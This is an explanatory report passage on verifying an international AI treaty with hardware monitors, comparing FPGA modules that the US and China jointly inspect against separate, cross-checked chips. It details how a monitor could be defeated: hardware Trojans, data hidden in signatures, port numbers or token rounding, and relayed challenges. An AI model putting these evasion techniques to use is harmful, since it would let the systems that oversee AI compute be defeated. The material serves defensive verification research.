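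The comparison with warhead inspections is weakest on time. A barrier measures one object for a few minutes or hours, while people from both sides can be nearby, and then deletes the data. A module on a data center's cables might run for years with nobody from the inspecting state in the building. It would also have to work much faster. The IBX II can record at most about 20,000 pulses a second, while a single 100-gigabit network cable can carry 100,000 bits during one clock cycle of the Apple's 1-megahertz processor. A very simple processor could perhaps check a small sample of the traffic or sign the final report, but something like an FPGA would have to do the counting.

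## Running the assurance steps jointly with a rival state

At LoA3, NSA assumes someone with full access is working for an enemy, so it has independent American teams check each other's work. A treaty procedure could replace one of those teams with a team from the rival state.

Suppose the United States and China agree to put 100 treaty modules in each country's data centers. Each module contains one FPGA, and all the FPGAs are the same commercial model from an American vendor. The two states buy 600 of them. Each state tests 60. Another 200 go into the modules, and the remaining 280 stay in reserve for repairs, replacements and disputes. Each state is the host for the modules on its own soil and the inspecting state for the rest. Their engineers have already agreed on the HDL.

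### Buying and storing the chips

Each state buys 300 chips from authorized distributors in several countries, in small orders through ordinary companies. NSA encourages programs to spread their purchases because this makes them harder for a saboteur to target. Neither state needs to watch the other's buyers, as long as all the chips go into one pool and each state can test any of them.

The pool sits in a warehouse in a third country, with one lock for each state. Brotz counts equipment as provided by whoever last had sole control of it, so neither state should be alone with the chips once they arrive. Most of NSA's storage rules also work for a joint warehouse. Staff track every chip by its identifier, log the time and reason for each visit, and keep the whole design team out. Each state keeps its own log. NSA also wants numbered seals on shipments, with a label that has instructions to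 notify both the sender and the recipient if a seal is broken. In the joint version, if a seal is broken or the two logs disagree, the affected chips are sent to the laboratories as extra samples and are never used in a module.

### Choosing chips by commit and reveal

The two states need to divide up the chips at random without trusting each other's random numbers. They first agree on a numbered list of the 600 chips, and then proceed as follows:

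1. Each state secretly picks a long random number.
2. Each gives the other a hash of its number. This is the commitment.
3. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
4. Both combine the two numbers and feed the result into an agreed shuffling program. The first 60 chips on the shuffled list go to the American laboratory, the next 60 to the Chinese one and the next 200 into modules.

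For example, to pick one chip, the states could add their numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 600. If the United States picks 412 and China picks 305, the total is 717 and they take chip 117. Without the hashes, China could wait to hear 412 and then answer 305 to get chip 117. The real numbers must be much longer than three digits, or China could hash every possible number and find the one that matches the American hash. The result is random as long as at least one state picks its number at random.

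The state that reveals last can still work out the result first and refuse to continue. Suppose it has planted one altered chip, which has a one in three chance of going into a module. If it could demand a second draw whenever the first didn't select that chip, the chance would rise to 56%. The treaty should therefore treat a refusal as a failed inspection. The states would then discard the lot, and the one that refused would pay for the next.

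### Inspecting the samples separately

Each state takes its 60 chips home and tests them without observers from the other state. This keeps each laboratory's abilities secret, and observers aren't needed because neither state has to trust the other's results. Each state runs the less destructive AS6171 tests on all 60 of its chips and delayers three of them.

American programs send their delayering results to JFAC, including the coordinates of the areas they examined. The two states would instead send their results to each other. They could exchange hashes of their reports before the reports themselves, so that neither could adjust its findings after reading the other's.

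Each state should count only its own sample when it calculates its confidence. Suppose the United States altered 30 of the 300 chips it bought, in a way that the less destructive tests always reveal. By the usual sampling formula, China's 60 chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip. Adding the 60 chips in the American laboratory would raise the chance to 99.9%, but the United States would be unlikely to report its own sabotage. China could reach 99.9% by itself if the rules let it draw all 60 from the chips the United States bought, but it would then learn nothing about the chips its own buyers obtained, which a distributor could have altered.

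The figures are much worse for a change inside the die that only delayering reveals. By delayering three chips, China would have a 14% chance of catching one of the 30 altered chips, about ten of which would go into modules. For a 90% chance, it would have to delayer about 43. If each die measured 100 square millimeters, that would take one microscope roughly 18 years at the speed of the 2023 trial on 28-nanometer chips. Laser scanning would help because it leaves the chips usable, so the states could scan all 200 module chips together. For a change to the masks, delayering three chips is enough if the golden sample is sound.

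If one laboratory finds something suspicious, it gives the coordinates to the other, which checks the same place on one of its own chips. If both see the change, they reject the lot. If only one does, they draw more chips from the reserve, examine them together, and reject the lot if they still disagree. False alarms would be expensive under this rule, so before buying anything, the two states should measure how often each comparison method wrongly fails a good design, as Brotz also recommends.

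### Building the configuration file twice

While the laboratories work, engineers in each country build the configuration file from the agreed HDL, using separately bought copies of the vendor's software. Again, nobody needs to watch, because a state that skipped the build and copied the other's hash would only lose its own check on the file.

The two teams must agree beforehand to remove the file's header before hashing and check it separately, because the header may contain a timestamp and a single different bit changes the whole hash. Both teams also run the same scripts, so a malicious script would give them identical bad files. NSA tells reviewers to look in scripts for unexpected file paths, odd filenames and suppressed outputs, and each state should do this for itself.

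NSA also wants the design work done on an isolated network, because compromised software could send the design to an enemy. Both states would know the module's design, but China would still want to isolate American software from its other computers.

If the hashes differ, nobody loads a file until the engineers have traced the difference together. If the hashes match, each state still runs its own equivalence checker on the file, in case the vendor's official release is compromised.

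### Assembly and keys

Brotz mentions an arrangement in which the host supplies some components, the inspecting state supplies others, and the two assemble the equipment together. For the modules, a contractor could mount the chips at the joint site, which would replace NSA's cleared facility, while people from both states watch. Each state's team would then run NSA's checks on every board, using its own copy of the agreed file.

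The states wait until then to hold another commit-and-reveal draw, which assigns each module to a country. Anyone who tampered with a board during assembly would not have known where it would end up.

Each FPGA then gets a public key from each state so that it can check both signatures on its configuration file. The module also needs a private key to sign its reports, and neither state should know it. Each state could enter a secret random value, which the module would mix with random bits of its own to generate the key. The module would then show only the matching public key. Even if someone had rigged the module's random number generator, neither state could work out the private key, because each would lack the other's secret value. This would prevent the host from forging reports and the inspecting state from forging one that accused the host of cheating.

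If a board fails any check, the states set it aside and examine every board assembled on the same day. The checks reveal the board's full design to both sides, but not the keys.

### Protecting secrets and checking modules for years

The NSA guides do not cover keeping the application's design secret or most of a device's working life, so the two states would have to write their own rules for both.

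The host mainly worries that a module will leak data from its data center. The host can insist on short reports of a fixed length, read each one and forward it at a fixed time, so that a Trojan cannot send messages through the timing. The digital signature is harder to control. In many signature schemes, one message has a huge number of valid signatures, and a Trojan could hide data in its choice of signature. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia noticed this problem in the late 1970s, while studying a plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning which silos held them. The module should therefore use a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature.

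To guard against tampering, the inspecting state can send the module a random number at any time and check the signed answer. If the FPGA has no built-in identifier, a soft PUF can provide one. NSA recommends keeping the PUF's output inside the chip and using it only to answer the random number.

For equipment at unguarded sites, NSA suggests encrypting the configuration file and storing pieces of the decryption key in different parts of the system. These measures would slow a thief, but a host could spend years trying to break into a module. The modules also need a case that erases the signing key when opened.

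The inspecting state should also remove some modules for examination. Suppose each year it takes five of the host's 100 modules, chosen by commit and reveal, and replaces them from the reserve. If the host keeps ten modules rigged and the examination always detects the rigging, the inspecting state has a 42% chance of catching one in the first year and a 93% chance within five years. The modules may contain traces of the host's data, so the two states should examine them together in the host's country and destroy them there.

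A failed remote check should lead to a second attempt and then a visit within a few days. If the visit shows a broken part, the states replace it. If it shows tampering, inspectors examine all 100 modules. Without such a rule, any dead power supply could lead one state to accuse the other of tampering.

### How well two states replace two teams

Two rival governments are less likely to collude than two American teams, but both would still depend on the American vendor. In NSA's procedure, the vendor provides the public keys for the chips' identifiers, a signed hash of the design software and usually the layout or reference chip for the delayering. If the United States secretly controlled the vendor, it could falsify all of these, and the Chinese team would still see matching builds and delayered chips that looked correct.

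China could rely less on the vendor by using its own soft PUFs, reference chips and equivalence checker, but these would not reveal a flaw in the vendor's original design. Choosing a Chinese vendor would give the United States the same problem.

Putting an American and a Chinese FPGA in each module, and requiring their counts to agree, would protect better against false counts. It would not protect the host's secrets, because one bad chip is enough to leak them, so the host would still need to control what leaves the module. Using two vendors would also double the inspection work.

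Each state also learns from the joint procedure how to attack the module. The host receives 60 sample chips, the HDL and the board design, and it sees how the inspectors work. The two states have to assume that the host knows everything except the keys and the results of future random draws.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the host could buy the same commercial chip and study it anyway. The treaty mainly gives it access to the design of the board and the case. The states could limit the value of this knowledge by keeping visits unannounced and choosing modules at random. However, a state could still find a flaw during inspection and keep it secret.

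### Export controls and secrecy rules

The US Commerce Department's control list covers "commodities," "software," and "technology," according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. American officials would therefore have to classify the chips, design software, and technical information separately before sharing them with China.

An FPGA falls under a fairly strict export-control entry, 3A001, if it has more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs or if its serial links can together carry at least 500 gigabits a second in one direction. Exporters generally need a license to send such a chip to China. Smaller FPGAs often fall under the lighter entry 3A991, though even these can need a license if the recipient is a military user or on a US blacklist. Versions of the same model can fall under different entries, as Intel's *Stratix® V 5SGXA7 FPGA* page shows. A module that monitored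 five 100-gigabit network cables would need a chip that reached the 500-gigabit limit, which would put the chip under 3A001.

The security features that NSA recommends can also complicate the export. An Altera representative confirmed on the company's customer forum that Altera lists one of its newer FPGAs under 5A002, an export-control entry for encryption products (Lancelot, *FPGA A5ED013AB23AE2V Security Category*).

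Export controls on most chip design software are light, according to a blog from Cadence, which sells it. But the trade bulletin *export controls established on four emerging and foundational technologies* describes a US control on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which are used in very advanced processes. The rules can also change quickly. In May 2025, the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement about five weeks later. If the US imposed a similar requirement during a treaty, China might be unable to repeat a build.

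The newest US rule concerns AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It does not target ordinary FPGAs, but it could affect a custom treaty chip. Foundries must presume that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips for data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule leaves some chip designers fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A design company owned by both states could therefore find the presumption harder to overcome. Using an older manufacturing process would probably avoid the problem, and would make the chips easier to inspect.

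The State Department controls defense technical data under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Showing a controlled design to a foreign engineer counts as an export under these rules, even inside the United States, and the United States has a general policy of refusing licenses for China. American engineers therefore could not bring designs or test records from a weapons program to the joint site, and should start with civilian parts and new drawings.

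A rival state would also lack access to some of JFAC's information. NSA tells LoA3 programs to consult the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program and to report flaws in design tools to it. The exchange shares reports of counterfeit parts among American and Canadian agencies and their suppliers. A Chinese laboratory could not join it or use JFAC's portal, so the two states would need their own list of known problems with the chosen chip and software.

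NSA's published material is much easier to use, because export rules generally do not cover publicly available information. Its guidance page includes the threat catalogs, the best practices for all three levels and the procedures for reviewing purchased HDL. Anyone can also buy AS6171. The two states could publish the module's HDL so that export rules would generally not cover it either.

A treaty would need new legal permissions for the rest. US export rules already have an exception for certain equipment sent to international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. Congress or the Commerce Department could create a similar one for treaty modules. China would have to make matching exceptions to its own export control and state secrets laws.

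### Common Criteria as a model of shared evaluation

Governments already accept some of each other's security evaluations. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. According to the Common Criteria website, national schemes certify products based on these evaluations, and the other signatories to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognize the certificates. Some signatories accept certificates but don't issue them.

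The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, when Cyprus joined, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The United States is a member, but CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* does not list China or Russia as members. China has adopted the underlying standard as a national standard, so Chinese and Western evaluators already share much of their vocabulary, but they do not accept each other's results.

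India and Pakistan both belong to the CCRA, and India issues certificates, so Pakistan has agreed in principle to recognize evaluations from a nuclear-armed rival. But according to Corsec's *Two New Countries Join CCRA*, the arrangement covers evaluations only up to the second of seven assurance levels, and members have no duty to recognize certificates at levels 5 to 7. Under an earlier text of the arrangement, a member could also decline to recognize a certificate if doing so conflicted with its national law or regulations. Even governments that are mostly friendly to each other keep the right to repeat the most demanding evaluations themselves.

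The most useful part for a treaty is the way members check each other's schemes. The CCRA Management Committee's *Operating Procedures* (2004) describe a team from other members that studies a scheme's documents, visits for two weeks, reviews at least two evaluations and can interview the evaluators. American and Chinese engineers could visit each other's chip laboratories in the same way before the treaty began, and bring some altered chips to see whether the hosts detected them. These visits could show that a laboratory was competent but not that it would be honest later, so each state would still test its own 60 chips.

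### Which practices two rivals could use

| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the HDL | Usable jointly | Each state can read the same code at home |
| Reproducible builds | Usable jointly | Each state can repeat the build, if both can license the software |
| Random selection of chips | Usable jointly | Commit and reveal works if either state is honest |
| Physical inspection under AS6171 | Usable jointly | The methods are commercial, and each state tests its own sample |
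| Planting bad chips to test a laboratory | Usable jointly | It measures results, not loyalty |
| Logical equivalence checking | Usable with changes | Each state needs its own checker and a readable file format |
| Vendor's cryptographic identifiers | Usable with changes | The vendor may have given one state copies of the keys |
| Soft PUFs | Usable with changes | The code cannot stay secret from the host |
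| Storage and custody records | Usable with changes | Each state needs its own lock, seals and log |
| Validation after assembly | Usable with changes | A joint site must replace the cleared facility |
| Signing keys in a security module | Usable with changes | Each state must hold a key, and the FPGA must require both signatures |
| Remote checks after installation | Usable with changes | The host could relay the questions to another chip, so visits are also necessary |
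| Trusted supplier accreditation | National only | It rests on US clearances and control of the site |
| Security clearances | National only | They show loyalty to one of the two rivals |
| JFAC's evaluations of chip families | National only | A rival cannot check a report that JFAC found nothing |
| JFAC's portal and the US counterfeit reporting system | National only | A Chinese laboratory cannot get access |

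## Whether a treaty needs an FPGA that both sides trust

Buying, delayering and guarding hundreds of chips together is a lot of work, and both states still depend on the vendor afterwards. Researchers who study AI treaties disagree about whether it is worth doing. Some want rival states to build monitoring devices that both can trust. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, argues that each state should use its own chips and check what the other's chips send out.

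### Hashing a data center's traffic

The two approaches can be compared on one task, recording everything that enters and leaves an AI data center without showing any of it to the inspecting state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), a paper on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a way to do this. A device on the cables hashes each group of packets as it passes. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the traffic.

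Months later, the inspecting state can pick any hash and ask the host to explain it. The host feeds the original data into a closed computing facility. The facility hashes the data again to confirm that it is the same traffic, then reruns the AI model to check whether the declared prompt produces that answer.

Suppose the device hashes packets in groups of 150, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). The model answers one question with 120 tokens and the next with 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The host keeps an index of which tokens each hash covers so that it can find the right records. If the host had disguised the results of a secret project as answers, the rerun would not reproduce them. The inspecting state can check only a random sample of the hashes. If 1% of all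 hashes covered false records, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The groups must not be too small, or the inspecting state could guess what is in them. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so anyone could hash all of them and recognize a packet that held only one. Longer texts are harder to guess. The paper assumes a specialized chip that can try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, and about 1,000 plausible choices for each new token. The chip could then guess texts of up to

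log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7 tokens.

Hashing a hundred packets at a time would make guessing hopeless.

The task does not need a very advanced chip. By the paper's estimate, a data center with 100,000 AI chips would send out about 320 gigabits a second. Twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit could handle that and would use about 13% of the lookup tables in an FPGA that costs around $4,000. The host would need about €22.5 million of hard disks to store a year of traffic, less than 1% of what such a data center costs.

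A Trojan in the hashing chip could still ruin the scheme. The Trojan could send the hash of an innocent file whenever a certain pattern appeared in the traffic, and the host would pass every later challenge. A Trojan designed to help the inspecting state could send out pieces of the traffic in place of hashes.

### The case for one device that both states trust

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify a treaty, from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programs. One is a network tap that logs a random sample of the data passing between AI chips or servers. Both states would use the same open design, which should be as simple as possible and which they might develop together. The host would scan the finished taps, take some apart and watch the manufacturing and assembly. The inspecting state would rely on a supply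 chain that it trusts, its own vetting and tamper-evident cases, some of which it would open at random.

To check the chips, Baker and colleagues suggest delayering a random sample, photographing the layers, and comparing the pictures with the declared design. To save time, a laboratory could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer and photograph all the layers at once. Since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, this could use up 100 chips and would require many microscopes. Baker and colleagues warn that securing devices this thoroughly may be "slow, technically challenging, and expensive". They also mention the Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source of chips that an inspecting state could trust. This would help only if that state were the United States or a close ally.

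*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a more demanding design, in which a secure processor sits next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could prove where the chip is, or save copies of the chip's memory so that inspectors can compare them with the work the host declared. It would have to protect a private key from a host that has physical possession of the device and might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

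Scher and Thiergart estimate that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. New AI chips with better built-in security would take at least two years to develop and more than a year after that to replace most of the old ones. They concede that each state would worry about a back door in the processor or its case. Their suggestions include monitoring the factories, evaluating the designs together and testing the finished chips.

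Three years seems short for two rivals, since the United States and Russia took seven years to get from the end of the Trilateral Initiative to a demonstration of the AVNG. But Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks, and the AVNG never had that much.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a third proposal, made by Harack and colleagues at Oxford in 2025, for "digital perimeters" that record hashes of a cluster's traffic. A perimeter determines where to measure, but the two states would still have to decide whose chips do the measuring.

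### The case against trusting the same chip

Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends giving much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. It aims for a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%.

Cankaya argues, in part, that protecting a chip's supply chain takes years and expensive infrastructure even when only one country has to trust the result, and links to Marie Mak's 2015 testimony about the Trusted Foundry Program as evidence. The testimony is fair evidence of cost and dependence. It is weaker evidence about a treaty module, because the program existed to make advanced custom chips and protect secret designs, while a hashing device could use an ordinary FPGA and a public design.

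Cankaya also points out that a simple hashing circuit cannot read an optical cable by itself. A receiver must first turn the light into bits, and it contains a sophisticated signal processor. Two states that had spent years examining the FPGA would have to start again with the receiver. The objection is strong because the defense guides mostly cover the FPGA.

The argument from Trojans in the doping is less convincing. Cankaya calls these Trojans nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy, but Sugawara and colleagues had already used it to see them.

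The working paper also relies on the nuclear record, including the 2016 statement that no accepted method can prove electronics clean, but it does not require such proof for its own design. It assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so a treaty only needs to make the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, larger than the expected gain from cheating. Two states could apply the same test to an FPGA they had examined together.

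According to Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a survey of chip verification, also from 2026, that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This supports Cankaya and colleagues' caution, but the joint procedure would combine several techniques.

### How separate chips can check each other

The alternative depends on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber so that two devices receive the same signal. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together. It has no transistors or software, so either state can examine it under a microscope. With splitters in place, the hashing would work roughly like this:

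1. Splitters copy the data center's traffic to the inspecting state's hashing chip and to the host's own equipment.
2. The inspecting state's chip computes the hashes and sends them out on a single fiber.
3. A splitter on that fiber gives the host a copy. The host computes the same hashes and compares them, so it would notice if the chip sent anything else.
4. A forwarding device that belongs to the host receives the hashes and sends them on as fresh light at fixed times. This removes any message hidden in the timing or the properties of the light.
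5. Another splitter sends a copy of the forwarded signal back to the inspecting state's chip, which checks that the host has not changed a hash.
6. Both states note when each hash arrives and store it.

The host could also hide messages in the packet headers, which the hashes do not cover. When a computer opens a connection, it typically chooses a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so each choice can carry nearly 15 hidden bits. An "active warden", a device that rewrites such fields, can replace the port numbers with random ones. The two states would generate the random numbers by commit and reveal, and each would watch the warden's output through a splitter to confirm that the warden used them.

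The closed facility that reruns the model needs more powerful computers. Cankaya proposes three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the facility only if all three agree. Each cluster pairs a small, trusted controller with fast AI chips that nobody has to trust. The controller gives the AI chips the prompt but not the host's declared answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy it.

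### What researchers have simulated and built

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes the gateway as a concept that the team had tested only in simulation. The Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a 100-gigabit cable is about 2,500 times faster. The team expected that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

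Many of the parts exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, though it does not have to worry that a foreign government built them. In 2020, researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need one hardwired into an FPGA, which nobody has made. An earlier project, TrustGuard, built an FPGA prototype that checks a processor's results before releasing them. Its circuit is only 3,543 lines of HDL, few enough for two states to review closely.

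The biggest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Small rounding differences can change which token a model picks, so a rerun may not match exactly and the auditors have to tolerate some deviation. A cheating host could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A jointly trusted chip would have the same problem, because it would hash answers containing hidden data like any others.

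Cankaya's solution is to have the host log details such as the software version and the number of requests in each batch, so that a rerun can reproduce the rounding exactly. A proof of concept has done this for one small model. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* is another 2026 proposal in which neither state trusts the other's hardware. It instead measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, because a better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

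Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the closed facility. They could let the host show that it ran a certain model without revealing the model or the data. In one experiment, one AI chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, three chips could do about 300 proofs a day, but proofs for today's largest models would take much longer. Even with these proofs, the inspecting state would need a trustworthy chip on the cable to record the hashes.

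### Each state still has to trust its own chips

Cross-checking protects a state from its rival's chips but not from a Trojan in its own. Suppose the United States installs its hashing chip in a Chinese data center, and China has secretly compromised that model of FPGA. The chip sends a false hash, the Chinese equipment reports no problem, and the splitters deliver exact copies of that hash. The United States would be relying on an FPGA bought on the commercial market, as it does in its radars and missiles.

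Cankaya's own rules make this harder, because the working paper treats a chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state that relies on it made and assembled it at home. Most FPGAs from American vendors are made abroad and would fail this test. The United States could relax the rule and rely on the LoA3 checks, or have an accredited factory make a chip with an embedded FPGA, as NSA has done once. Hashing is simple enough that an older manufacturing process would probably work. But the optical receivers would need the same treatment, so Cankaya's objection to joint chips applies here too.

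The working paper's other answer is for each state to use several simple devices from different supply chains and compare their outputs. A rival would then have to compromise all of them in a coordinated way. A state could also keep its choice of chips secret until installation, which would be impossible with a joint module.

A chip's origin also matters less once the host has had sole control of it, which Brotz's rule takes into account. Cankaya therefore assumes constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters, along with radio and sound sensors. Inspectors would examine the splitters at random and could take some to a laboratory. The paper leaves open how to install the devices securely, power them and raise an alarm when two chips give different results.

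A jointly trusted module would need much of the same guarding, since a host could run a secret cable around either device. Neither would detect a data center that the inspecting state did not know about, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave outside their scope. The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret work from getting out, so it would not directly reveal a secret training run whose results stayed in the building. It also does little to stop hidden instructions from coming in.

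The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an inspecting state could use its own suppliers and run the same computation on devices from several of them. Cankaya wrote in an earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, that a tap's logic could be simple enough to inspect physically. The Oxford-hosted paper still treats transparent designs and supply chains as a useful extra layer of defense.

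### Where separate chips would not fit

For hashing traffic at the edge of a data center, a treaty probably doesn't need an FPGA that both states trust. There are relatively few cables to watch, they are usually optical, and there is room for both states' equipment.

The case for a joint chip is stronger inside the data center. The connections between an AI chip and its memory sit within one package, so there is no fiber to split. Scher and Thiergart's secure processor would also have to work alone in its sealed case. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 AI chips in 2024, and two states could hardly each install and guard their own processor beside every one. If a treaty depended on seeing what individual AI chips were doing, both states would have to trust the same small processor or accept less information.

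The choice also determines which American practices would be useful:

| Defense practice | One jointly trusted module | Separate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers and clearances | Little use | The United States can use them for its own chips |
| JFAC's evaluations of chip families | Little use | The United States can use them and keep the findings secret |
| Physical inspection under AS6171 | Each state tests a sample from a shared pool | Each state tests its own chips |
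| Reproducible builds and equivalence checking | The two states compare their results | Two teams within each state compare theirs |
| Validation after assembly | Both states check every board | Each state checks its own boards, and both examine the splitters |

If each side used its own chips, the United States could use nearly all of its existing assurance system, including the parts that no rival would accept, because it would only have to convince itself. China would need an equivalent system. A smaller country in the treaty might have neither a chip industry nor a laboratory that could delayer a modern FPGA, so it would have to use another state's chips and trust that state. A jointly examined module with a public design would at least give it evidence from two governments with strong reasons to look for each other's Trojans.
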